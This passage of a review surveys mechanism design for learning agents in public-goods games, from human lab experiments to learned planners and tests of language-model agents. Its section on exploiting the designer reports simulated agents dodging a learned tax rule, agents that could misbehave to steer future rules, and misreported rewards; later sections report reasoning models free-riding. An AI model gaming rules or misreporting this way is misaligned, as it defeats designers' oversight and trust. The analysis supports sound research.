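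The four-agent example with γ = 16 shows how the proof works. Suppose each agent must request between −4 and 6. The best reply to three requests of −4 is −1.14, and the best reply to three requests of 6 is 3.14. Any request outside that range does worse than some request inside it, whatever the others do, so the learners drop it. Once nobody makes those requests, the same reasoning narrows the range to between 0.08 and 1.92, then to between 0.61 and 1.39, and so on until only 1 is left. The proof applies to any agents that stop making requests that are reliably worse, however they learn.

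Chen notes that supermodularity is sufficient but not necessary for convergence, as the row for γ = 4 illustrates, and that it doesn't determine which equilibrium a group will reach when there are several. Chen cites an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in which groups of 14 to 16 people played a supermodular game with seven equilibria. The groups drifted toward the worst equilibrium, in which everyone makes the minimum effort. When pairs played the same game, 12 of 14 reached the best one.

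### Experiments with people

Chen and Plott tested the penalty by having groups of five Caltech undergraduates play the Groves–Ledyard game for 25 paid rounds with γ at 1 and 25 with γ at 100. Two groups began with the low penalty and two with the high one. All participants had payoff tables. They valued the good very differently, but the efficient amount was 5 units in both conditions.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
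|---|---|---|
| Individual choices at equilibrium | 38% | 80% |
| Rounds at the efficient amount | 28% | 47% |
| Average amount supplied | 4.70 | 4.91 |
| Share of the maximum group payoff | 91.1% | 97.7% |

The group payoffs understate the difference, because one participant's penalty is another's refund and the two cancel in the total. The individual responses show it more clearly. With the low penalty, the participant who reacted most strongly should have cut its request by 0.77 for each extra unit the others requested. With the high penalty, all five should have raised their requests by between 0.20 and 0.25. A group that responded only to the previous round would have overshot by about 40 per cent more each time, based on the calculated responses for γ = 1. Averaging over all earlier rounds would have damped the swings, which may help explain why the low-penalty groups still did fairly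 well.

A larger experiment found the same contrast. *Dynamic Stability of Nash-Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms* reports that Chen and Fang-Fang Tang ran 21 independent sessions comparing a low and a high penalty γ with a mechanism by Mark Walker. Every session with the high penalty converged quickly to the equilibrium and stayed there. The sessions with the low penalty or Walker's mechanism did not converge.

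These results fit the theory, but they don't show how large γ must be for people to settle on the intended outcome. For Chen and Plott's participants, requests reinforce each other when γ is at least 18, while the contraction condition requires only that γ be above 6.75. The experiment tested γ = 1, far below both thresholds, and γ = 100, far above both, so it can't show which condition predicts behaviour better or how well people would do with a penalty of 10.

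Healy compared five mechanisms under the same conditions. Each had four groups of five Caltech students, who played for 50 rounds knowing only their own values. The efficient amount of the public good was about 4.8 units.

| Mechanism | Predicted equilibrium | What the groups did |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contributions | Too little of the good | Moved close to equilibrium |
| Equal cost shares | Too much of the good | No consistent convergence |
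| Groves–Ledyard, γ = 100 | Efficient | Moved close to equilibrium |
| Walker | Efficient, and nobody loses by taking part | No convergence, with heavy losses |
| VCG with a variable amount | Efficient amount, with a small loss of money | Usually near the efficient amount |

In theory, Walker's rule is the most attractive of the five. It arranges the agents in a ring and sets each agent's price per unit from the requests of its two neighbours. In equilibrium each agent pays a price equal to its own marginal value (a Lindahl allocation), so no agent is worse off than without the good. But if all five requests are one unit too high, each agent's best reply is four units too low. In 38 of the 50 rounds, average efficiency was not significantly higher than if the groups had built nothing and kept their endowments, and in four rounds it was significantly lower. The average amount of the good looked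 reasonable because large overshoots and undershoots cancelled out.

### Truthful rules and harmless lies

The VCG groups did best overall, although Healy cautions that the ranking may depend on the values he gave his participants. Participants in these groups reported two numbers to describe how they valued the good. Truthful reporting was a dominant strategy, but only 54 per cent of reports were truthful, rising to 59 per cent in the last ten rounds. At least one of the five participants misreported in every one of the 200 plays of the game.

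Most of the lies did not reduce the liar's payoff. If the group is going to build 4.8 units, an agent that overstates B by 1 and A by 9.6 gets the same amount of the good and pays the same charge as if it had reported truthfully. Of the false reports, 81 per cent lay within 10 degrees of the line of reports that would have been equally good given the other participants' recent play. One group repeated the same partly false reports for the final 19 rounds. No member could have gained more than half a unit of the experimental currency by changing their report, and typical earnings were over 300 units a round.

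The group did not settle on the truthful equilibrium, but it still got the right amount of the good. False reports like these do no harm if a company uses its agents' reports only to decide how many tests to write, but they will give it wrong answers if it also uses them to decide which agents' work is most valuable. A false report is also safe only while the other agents keep behaving as they did before.

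Agents are more likely to report truthfully when every lie lowers their payoff. In an experiment by Cason and colleagues that Healy describes, only half of the pairs played the truthful equilibrium under the pivotal rule, where many lies leave the decision unchanged. Under a version where the amount of the public good could vary and each participant reported a single number, 81 per cent of pairs were truthful. For repeated use, Healy recommends rules of this kind, under which telling the truth does strictly better than any other report. The recommendation should apply more strongly to reinforcement learners, since a learner that earns the same reward for lying as for telling the truth gets no signal to prefer the truth.

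### From people to machines

No single learning model explains all the human data. In Chen and Plott's experiment, best replies to the previous round matched 40 per cent of choices with the low penalty and 80 per cent with the high one. Best replies to the average of all previous rounds matched 52 and 81 per cent. Healy tested averages over one to ten rounds and found that five rounds fitted best. In Chen and Tang's experiment, models in which people repeat choices that earned good payoffs fitted the unstable sessions better than a model in which people forecast others' moves from past play. When γ is high, nearly every model predicts the same choices, so a good fit there is weak evidence about how people learn.

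The theorems apply to machines more easily than the experimental results do. Milgrom and Roberts's result requires only that a learner drop inferior strategies, which a program can do as well as a student if it has some way to identify them. Chen and Plott's participants could look up the payoff of any request, and Healy's had a calculator for the payoffs of hypothetical requests. A simple reinforcement learner has no such aid, and if it stops experimenting early, it may settle on a poor request without ever comparing it with a better one.

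Arifovic and Ledyard (2004), in *Scaling Up Learning Models in Public Good Games*, ran three learning algorithms in Groves–Ledyard mechanisms to see how well they reproduced human play. Reinforcement learning did badly. Individual evolutionary learning, in which each agent maintains a population of candidate strategies, did significantly better. They concluded that an algorithm needs four abilities to keep up with people:

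- considering what would have happened under choices it didn't make;
- concentrating on what is important;
- forgetting history that no longer matters;
- trying new things.

They tested whether an algorithm behaves like a person, not whether it reaches the efficient amount, and their work predates current deep reinforcement learning. Still, it gives reason not to assume that γ = 100 will work for any learner because it worked for Caltech students. The evolutionary algorithm did behave much like people. *A behavioral model for mechanism design* (Arifovic and Ledyard, 2011) found that people were slightly faster, less stable and less efficient than the algorithm, with very small differences at γ = 50 and γ = 100.

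Larger groups need a larger γ, because the penalty's effect on how one agent responds to another is γ/n. In later simulations, Arifovic and Ledyard found that if γ rises in proportion to the number of agents, the evolutionary algorithm converges the same way regardless of group size. For a fixed B, the threshold of 2nB also grows in proportion to n.

Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, which is less likely among five students, and a heavy penalty can slow the correction of shared mistakes. In the four-agent example with γ = 100, if the agents' errors differ and cancel out on average, each round of best replies removes about 70 per cent of them, because an agent that departs from the others is penalised. If all four make the same mistake, none departs from the average or incurs a penalty, so each round removes only 10 per cent. Removing nine-tenths of a shared error then takes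 about 21 rounds, compared with three when γ is 16. These figures are calculated from the best-reply formula and have no experiments with language models to support them, but they suggest that the heavy penalty that worked for a varied group of people could be a poor choice for a group of copies.

### Building stability into the rule

Chen (2002) proposed a rule meant to combine the stability of the Groves–Ledyard rule with Walker's guarantee that nobody loses. Each agent submits a request and a forecast of the total. The other agents' requests and forecasts determine its price per unit, and it pays penalties for its own forecasting error and for theirs. With suitable penalty weights and quasilinear values, the game is supermodular and has a single equilibrium, which is efficient and leaves every agent at least as well off as before. However, the budget may not balance until the agents reach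 equilibrium. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012) tested this rule and an earlier one by Taesung Kim on people. Under both rules, play approached the equilibrium but remained some distance away.

Chen's result depends on the assumption about values. Kim had shown that every mechanism that delivers Lindahl allocations is locally unstable for some set of preferences. The guarantee may fail if agents' values for the good depend heavily on how much money or compute they have left.

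Designers can also add reinforcement to a rule that lacks it, but this can backfire. In the d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet example, two agents each have a net value of +3 or −1, and a report of +3 earns a payment of 1 while a report of −1 earns 1.5. An agent with −1 never gains by exaggerating. Once such agents report honestly, an agent with +3 does best to be honest too, so learners should settle on honest reports without added reinforcement. The game is not supermodular, however, because an agent with +3 has less reason to report it when the other agent is already reporting +3.

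Suppose the designer makes it supermodular by adding a bonus of

(3/16) × own report × (the other's report − 1)

Honest reports average 1, so against an honest partner the bonus averages zero and truthful reporting remains an equilibrium. But there is now a second equilibrium, in which both agents report +3 whatever their true values. If one agent always reports +3, the project goes ahead regardless of the other's report, and the other gets 2.125 in payments and bonus for reporting +3 and 1.125 for reporting −1. In this equilibrium, the agents build a project that neither wants a quarter of the time. Learning agents may not end up in the truthful equilibrium.

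*A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei, 2026) automates more of the design for agents that share limited capacity, such as electric-car drivers choosing routes and destinations. Each agent submits the amount it wants and a price. The designer starts with a general quadratic payment formula, and a computer searches for coefficients that meet a set of matrix conditions. These conditions ensure a single equilibrium that maximises total value, balances the budget and leaves no agent worse off than if it had stayed out.

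The agents' satisfaction is random, so each must estimate its average value from samples. Garjani and colleagues supply a learning procedure in which each agent takes more samples as the rounds progress and moves only part of the way toward its best reply in each round. They prove that the average squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks to zero. Road capacity is rival, so this isn't yet a result about public goods. The guarantee also applies only to agents that follow the supplied procedure, which a company could install in its own agents but not in another company's.

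Garjani and colleagues also describe an older design in which agents exchange messages only with their neighbours in a network. Its convergence proof depends on a contraction condition like the one for the Groves–Ledyard rule, and the complexity of its messages grows faster than linearly with the number of agents. With a thousand agents, handling the messages may be a bigger obstacle than getting the incentives right.

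In another approach, the mechanism does the learning. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi et al., 2025) studies a principal who wants truthful reports from several agents over many rounds but starts out knowing nothing about their beliefs. Rules like d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's need that knowledge from the start. The paper's mechanism instead estimates the agents' beliefs from experience and sets payments that would keep them honest under any beliefs still consistent with the evidence. As the range of plausible beliefs narrows, the mechanism can reduce the payments.

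Han and colleagues prove that the agents report truthfully with high probability. The total extra cost, compared with knowing the beliefs in advance, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the extra cost per round is about a tenth as large. No truthful adaptive mechanism can do better in the long run. But the result assumes rational agents. If the agents are learning, their beliefs about one another may change as fast as the mechanism can estimate them, and payments based on earlier rounds may no longer be enough to keep their reports truthful.

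## Incentives learned alongside the agents

When the agents are learners, a designer can set incentives, predict how the agents will change their behaviour in response, and adjust the incentives so that the change helps the group.

Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation, because one optimisation problem contains another:

choose φ to maximise W(θ*) − α × cost(φ)

where each θᵢ* maximises Vᵢ(θ) + Bᵢ(θ, φ), given the other agents' θ*

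Here φ is the settings of the incentive rule and θᵢ is the settings of agent i's policy, the part of a learner that picks its actions. Vᵢ is the agent's original reward, Bᵢ is the reward or fine the rule adds, W is the sum of the original rewards, and α is the weight the designer puts on cost. An exact solution requires training the agents from start to finish under every φ the designer wants to compare. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) avoids this by looking only one learning step ahead.

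### One update

Take the four-agent linear public-goods game again, in which each agent has 10 units, and a contributed unit costs its giver 0.6 and raises the group's total by 0.6. Suppose each agent contributes 5 and, in every round, changes its contribution by the slope of its own payoff. A planner, which is a separate agent that hands out rewards, offers a bonus for each unit contributed. The bonus starts at zero. One update then goes as follows:

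1. The agents learn. The slope of each agent's payoff is the bonus minus 0.6, so each cuts its contribution from 5 to 4.4.
2. The planner works out what a slightly larger bonus would have done. Each extra 0.01 would have left each contribution 0.01 higher, and so raised the group's total by 4 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.024.
3. The planner moves the bonus in the direction that helps. With a step size of 0.1, it adds 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24.

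| Round | Bonus per unit | Change in each contribution | New contribution | Group total without bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.60 | 4.40 | 50.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −0.36 | 4.04 | 49.7 |
| 3 | 0.48 | −0.12 | 3.92 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 0.72 | +0.12 | 4.04 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 0.96 | +0.36 | 4.40 | 50.6 |
| 6 | 1.20 | +0.60 | 5.00 | 52.0 |

In general, the planner multiplies the incentive's effect on each agent's next learning step by that step's effect on the group, then adds up the results. Ordinary reinforcement learning would struggle here because the bonus arrives after the agents have chosen their actions, so its size doesn't affect the group's total for that round.

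This planner would keep raising the bonus forever, so Baumann and colleagues cap the rewards and count their cost, which depends heavily on the form of the incentive. A planner that knew every agent's payoff and had unlimited funds could pay each agent the sum of the others' payoffs, as a Groves mechanism does. If everyone contributed, the planner would pay out 192 to gain 24. A bonus just above 0.6 per unit costs about 24, and a fine of the same size on each unit withheld costs nothing once the agents comply.

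Baumann and colleagues' planner found the cheaper form of incentive by itself. They tested it on pairs of simple learners in several games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised the other's by 3. The planner rewarded cooperation at first, then switched to punishing defection once cooperation was common and defection rare. They also tested it on Chicken, where agents defect out of greed but not fear, and Stag Hunt, where they defect only because they fear that the other will. The table gives the probability that both agents cooperated after 4,000 episodes, averaged over ten runs.

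| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner that can only redistribute rewards | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner that estimates values from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

Temporary incentives were enough in Stag Hunt because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium there. Free-riding is a dominant strategy in a linear public-goods game, as defection is in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the planner has to stay in place. The planner also guided ten learners to cooperate in a larger Prisoner's Dilemma, but all of these learners only had to choose between cooperating and defecting.

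### The Cleanup game

Most public goods take longer to produce. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), by Edward Hughes and colleagues, introduced the standard test of this for reinforcement learners, a game called Cleanup. Agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Apples grow only while the waste in a nearby river stays below a threshold, and the waste keeps building up. Cleaning the river earns nothing and takes time away from collecting apples. The clean river is the public good, while the apples go to whoever reaches them first.

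A learner has to discover that cleaning the river produces apples later, on another part of the map, where another agent may eat them. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) describes the added difficulty as learning when and where to cooperate, as well as whether to. A group can do better if some agents clean and others harvest, so equal contributions aren't the goal.

Hughes and colleagues got agents to clean more by building into their reward functions a dislike of being better off than others. A dislike of being worse off did not have that effect. This remedy requires access to each agent's reward function, which a designer won't have if the agents belong to other companies.

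### Agents that reward one another

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses no central planner. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate neural network that decides how much reward to give every other agent, based on what it sees and what the others have just done. The agents play an episode and update their policies using all the rewards they received. They then play again, and each agent uses the results to adjust its reward-giving network to increase its own original reward, minus a penalty for what it gave away.

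Yang and colleagues use a two-agent escape game to show why the separate network matters. One agent must give up 1 point of reward to pull a lever that lets the other leave through a door and earn 10, so the best possible total is 9. Ordinary learners got negative totals. Learners that could give rewards as an extra action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs, because a gift benefits the giver only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later. The agents with separate networks consistently came close to 9.

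In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning, and the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected far more apples than inequity-averse agents or learners with a "give reward" action, and almost as many as a central controller trained on the joint reward.

Yang and colleagues' Cleanup result is weaker evidence than it looks. They used a simplified version in which agents faced in only one direction, and *D3C* (2020) reports that a standard learning algorithm reached maximal welfare there without rewards between agents. The escape game is better evidence that learning to give rewards helps, although it is much simpler.

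The learned rewards could also go wrong. Midway through training, the harvester rewarded successful cleaning much more than firing the cleaning beam and missing. Later, after its partner had stopped missing, the harvester also rewarded a scripted test agent that always missed. Yang and colleagues suggest that the network lost the distinction because its training no longer included misses.

An agent that can shape others' learning may also do so for its own benefit. When Yang and colleagues paired one of their agents with an ordinary learner in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the ordinary learner cooperated and their agent defected. Mutual defection gives each agent −2, while a lone cooperator gets −3 and its partner gets 0. Their agent can therefore make the ordinary learner cooperate by giving it a reward just above 1, which leaves that learner hardly better off than under mutual defection. The pair's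 total was about −3, better than the −4 from mutual defection but worse than the −2 from mutual cooperation.

### Binding contracts

Gifts are voluntary, so an agent can promise one and then keep its reward. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) make such promises binding in *Get It in Writing*. Before the game, one agent proposes a contract, a rule that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. If all the others accept, the transfers happen automatically. If any agent refuses, they play the original game. The contract changes which action earns an agent the most reward, without forcing it to take that action.

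One of their test games is a linear public-goods game with a multiplier of 1.2. With four agents, investing a unit costs the investor 0.7 net, so nobody invests without the contract. If the contract fines each agent 0.8 per unit it withholds and splits the fine among the others, investing everything becomes a dominant strategy. Nobody then pays a fine, and each agent gains 0.2.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward. (A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which agents make only threats they would want to carry out.) The proposer benefits from maximizing the total because the contract can also require the others to transfer reward to it when they sign. In the four-agent game, it can take almost 0.2 from each of the other three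 and keep nearly the whole gain of 0.8.

The contracts are voluntary, efficient and balance the budget, a combination that the impossibility results rule out for truthful rules. This is possible because the theorem assumes that everyone knows everyone's rewards. A proposer that did not know how much the others valued the good could ask for too much and lose their agreement. The theorem also covers only one proposer. With two or more, an agent may act wastefully to improve its position before another agent makes an offer, and the outcome can be inefficient.

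Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight learners. In Cleanup, the other agents transferred up to 0.2 of reward to an agent for each piece of waste it removed. The study compared contracts with selfish agents training separately, agents that could give gifts, and a central controller choosing every agent's actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning with contracts did well in the simple games but faltered in Cleanup with four and eight agents, probably because a proposer cannot judge a contract before the others have learned to respond to it.

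They therefore split the training into two stages. The agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which contracts to propose and accept. In Cleanup, this method's total reward at least matched the central controller's and exceeded that of the separate and gift-giving agents. The central controller isn't a strict upper limit, because the number of joint actions it has to search grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the linear public-goods game, the two-stage method did worse than both the controller and ordinary learning with contracts, so no single training method was best in every game.

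The researchers designed each set of contracts by hand, and the agents chose only the size of the payment. For Cleanup, the researchers had already worked out that the contracts should pay for waste removal. On a software project, it's much harder to specify in advance which maintenance work deserves a payment.

### A redistribution rule chosen by vote

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a planner for a game played by people. Four players contribute coins to a pool, which is multiplied by 1.6, and the planner decides how to divide it. One player starts each round with 10 coins, and the other three start with the same amount as one another, between 2 and 10 coins. Players tried two rules for ten rounds each and then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The planner was trained to win these votes.

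Training on live players would have taken too long, so the researchers recorded thousands of people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they contributed and voted. They used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won the imitators' votes, tested it on new people, added the new data, and repeated the process. The planner learned from these records how people adapt, so it didn't need a formula for their learning.

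Each of three standard rules has a weakness. An equal split rewards free-riders, and contributions under it fell over time. Paying each player 1.6 times their own contribution removes the dilemma but preserves the initial inequality. The third rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their coins they give, which can discourage the richer player. Suppose the players start with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and each gives half. The pool of 11 grows to 17.6 and each player receives 4.4, so the richer player ends with 9.4, less than the 10 they would have kept by giving nothing.

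The AI-designed rule also rewarded the share of coins given, but it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half.

| Alternative | Vote for the AI-designed rule |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 66.2% |
| Payment in proportion to coins given | 60.8% |
| Payment in proportion to share of coins given | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated rational players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 63.3% |

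The narrow win over the third rule disappeared at the highest level of inequality, where the AI-designed rule got 47.4 per cent of the vote, not significantly different from half. The rule trained on rational players is the most useful comparison for designers. When endowments were unequal, it paid mainly the three poorer players, and the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. When endowments were equal, it was about as popular as the AI-designed rule, so a designer who had tested only equal groups would have concluded that human data made no difference.

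### Neural networks and truthful rules

Koster and colleagues' planner could see how much each player had and contributed, so players didn't have to report private values. When values are private, a learned rule may reward lying. *Mechanism design for public projects via three machine learning based approaches* (Guo, Goel and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by searching only among rules that are truthful by construction.

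One kind of rule for funding a project that would benefit everyone offers each agent a fixed share of the cost and builds only if all accept. An agent cannot change its share, so it does best to accept exactly when the project is worth at least that much to it. Among such rules, equal shares are optimal for many common distributions of values, and in those cases machine learning cannot improve on them. Even the optimal rule can often fail to get the project built. If values are uniform between zero and the full cost, the chance that a large group unanimously accepts is only about 37 per cent.

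Unequal shares can get a project built much more often when some agents value it highly and others value it little. In one example with five agents, values cluster around 10 and 90 per cent of the cost. Equal shares get the project built about 7 per cent of the time, and the best unequal shares about 29 per cent. Charging one agent most of the cost works if that agent has a high value, whereas equal shares need all five agents to value the project at a fifth of its cost or more. Guo and colleagues found the best unequal shares by dynamic programming, without a neural network.

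Learning is more useful when the group can exclude agents that don't pay, as with a swimming pool or a software service. If an agent refuses its share, it drops out and the remaining agents get new offers. The designer therefore needs cost shares for every set of remaining agents, which for ten agents means 1,023 sets. In one of the three methods, a neural network takes the set as input and produces the shares. An agent's share must never fall when others leave, because otherwise the agent might accept a price above what the good is worth to it in the hope of a lower one later. Training penalises violations, and a simple rule against lowering offers can remove any that are left.

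Earlier neural-network auctions were only approximately truthful because they used penalties to discourage misreporting. Guo and colleagues' approach guarantees truthfulness, but its gains over simple rules vary. With ten agents and uniformly distributed values, offering equal shares to whoever remains serves 8.92 agents on average, and no rule of this kind can serve more than 8.99. With two types of agent, the networks often did better than the simple rule, but the result depended on where training began. In one ten-agent test, a network that started from a hand-made rule significantly outperformed one that started at random and got stuck.

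### What the designer has to know about the learners

The one-step method requires the planner to know each agent's policy settings and how the agent updates them. When Baumann and colleagues' planner had to estimate values from play, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 98.7 to 61.3 per cent, and the average reward it handed out rose from 0.77 to 3.31 a round. It could still see the learners' internal settings. Yang and colleagues' agents can estimate one another's policies from behaviour, and this worked in the escape game, though more slowly. Each agent still needs to know what the others observe, what rewards the others receive and that the others learn by reinforcement.

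Looking one step ahead also undervalues incentives that take many updates to work. Looking further ahead requires tracing a change in the incentive through every intermediate update of every agent, which takes a lot of computation with large neural networks. A language-model agent may have no updates to trace, because its developer usually fixes its weights before use and it adapts to a task through the text it reads.

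The review *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that treats the learners more like a black box. New simulated players adapt quickly to a rule in an inner loop, while the planner changes the rule slowly in an outer loop after seeing many groups. If both learned at the same speed, the planner would always be fitting the rule to behaviour the players had already abandoned. A rule trained this way for the redistribution game also worked with new groups of people.

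The simulated players must still resemble the real ones, which is hard because players behave differently under a new rule than under the one that produced the data. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a method that starts with random rules, then repeatedly collects human votes, trains imitators and improves the rule. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. A similar process for language-model agents would need fresh data whenever a new model behaved differently.

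Tacchetti and colleagues judged in 2025 that the field was still largely at the proof-of-concept stage. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has since offered a bilevel method for independent agents that converges for a certain class of problems. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a language model writes programs that serve as policies for ten agents in Cleanup. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) also has a language model write policies for such games, and examines whether the model does better with feedback on several social measures than with a single reward figure. All the agents in that study run the same code, so even complete success wouldn't show that ten separately trained, selfish agents could learn to reward one another. *CoopEval* (2026) repeats the older finding that independent learners in one-shot dilemmas tend towards defection, and compares mechanisms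 that might prevent defection among language models.

### Exploiting the designer

Agents that learn under a rule also learn to exploit its loopholes. In the AI Economist, a project that Tacchetti and colleagues review, simulated workers gathered materials and built houses while a planner set income taxes to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. The workers learned to pay less tax by moving income from one tax year to another. The planner could learn to respond because it was training against those workers, but it could not learn to respond to a tactic that appeared only after training ended.

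The proof for a Groves mechanism covers every report the other agents could make, while tests of a learned rule cover only the behaviour seen in training and evaluation. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that someone could probably train a participant to disrupt rules like the one in the voting game. Participants may also change their behaviour on purpose if they know it will shape the next version of the rule. For example, an agent that foresaw the switch from rewards to punishments in Baumann and colleagues' planner could keep refusing to cooperate so that the rewards continued.

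The planner also needs accurate information about the agents' rewards. It could observe these rewards in Baumann and colleagues' experiments, but companies may keep them private. If one company reported its agent's rewards at ten times their true size, a planner that maximised the total would give that agent ten times as much weight. Money offers a common scale, but a planner that used it for bonuses and fines would again face the problem of getting truthful reports.

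Even if agents report honestly, someone has to choose what the planner maximises. The AI Economist's objective led to marginal tax rates above 50 per cent at every income level, and up to 80 per cent on lower incomes, which few governments would accept. Koster and colleagues let the players' votes decide, and acknowledge that a majority could use such a system against a minority. They present it as a way to develop policies rather than a form of government by AI. If the voters were AI agents, the designer would also have to deal with agents voting more than once under false names.

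## How language-model agents behave in public-goods games

Payment rules, contracts and learned incentives work by changing what an agent earns. But a language-model agent reads about its payoffs in a prompt, and it may respond to the payoffs, to the wording around them, or to neither. A designer therefore needs to know how these agents behave without added incentives.

### Sharing a lake

Some early work used shared resources instead of contributions. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, they can carry on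 indefinitely. The lake isn't a pure public good, because a fish caught by one agent is no longer available to the others. But holding back works like a contribution, because one agent gives up part of its catch and all five share the benefit. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture and clean river water.

Piatti and colleagues wrote the instructions to encourage neither greed nor cooperation, and ran 15 simulations of up to 12 months for each model. The resource lasted the full year in 8 simulations with GPT-4o, 7 with Claude 3 Opus, 6 with GPT-4-turbo, 3 with Qwen-110B and 1 with GPT-4. With eight other models, it always ran out early. Four of those used it up in the first month every time, so each agent collected an average of 20 units, compared with the 120 it would have collected over the year by taking 10 a month.

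Poor foresight explains much of this apparent greed. When the researchers asked single models, outside any group, how much to take, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time between models. Adding one sentence to each agent's memory, stating the most each agent could take without shrinking the stock if everyone took the same amount, lengthened survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues based this sentence on the moral question "What if everybody does that?", but it also gave the agents a number that many of them could not work out, so the improvement may have come more from having that number than from moral reasoning.

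All these models are now old, but researchers still use the environment, as in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026).

### What people do

In a common laboratory version of the linear public-goods game, four people play ten rounds. Each gets 20 tokens a round, and every contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to each player. People usually contribute about half their tokens in the first round and less as the game goes on. Contributions fall by 0.91 tokens a round in the human data used for comparison in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). Many people are conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, so a few free-riders can lead the others to give less.

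Punishment can reverse the decline in contributions. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found in 2000 that contributions rise when players can pay to reduce one another's earnings after each round. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose each round between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and a group that allowed neither. People preferred the group without them at first, but by the end about 93 per cent had moved to the group with them, where contributions came close to the maximum.

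### Choosing whether to allow punishment

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same choice. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round they picked a group, received 20 tokens, and decided how many to contribute to that group's pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. If all seven joined the same group, each contributed token returned 0.23 tokens to its contributor. Members of the sanctioning group then had 20 more tokens they could use to reward or punish one another. Each token used gave the recipient 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment.

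Each agent received a prompt with the rules, its own last five rounds, and other agents' choices without stable names, and had to give a decision with reasons. The prompt included no goal, and the agents could not talk to each other. Most models played five full games, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort played only one each because of cost.

| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the sanctioning group | Contributions of 5 or less |
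|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk's experiment) | 18.3 | 93% in final rounds | near 0 in final rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
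| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. All of them contributed less than the four conventional models, and o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero. But the paper's title, which calls reasoning models free-riders, fits the two o1 models much better than o3-mini. At low and medium effort, o3-mini usually gave about half its tokens each round and rarely free-rode. Its average contribution also rose with reasoning effort, although the high-effort figure comes from a single game in which the agents swung between giving and withholding. Teo cites another 2025 study, by Li and Shirado, that also found more free-riding among reasoning models.

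The conventional models resembled people more in how much they contributed than in how they rewarded and punished each other. People in Gürerk's experiment gave out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model gave out more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o gave almost no punishments. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, so the group's total stays the same, whereas a punishment destroys 4 tokens. This probably explains why Llama 3.3 earned slightly less than GPT-4o, 46.8 against 48.1, even though it contributed 5 tokens more per round. Without punishments, Llama 3.3's contributions would have earned it about 51.

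### Contributions that don't decline

Two later studies used the four-player, ten-round game with a return of 0.4, so their results are easier to compare with human play. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models, all small enough for one consumer graphics card, and ran most of them 30 times. Eight of the eleven models with enough data started by contributing about half their tokens, which is the human average. None ended near the human figure of 15 per cent. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, including Gemma 2 9B, which rose from 50 to 99 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 55 to 97 per cent. Three didn't change, and only Qwen3-32B fell, from 15 per cent to zero.

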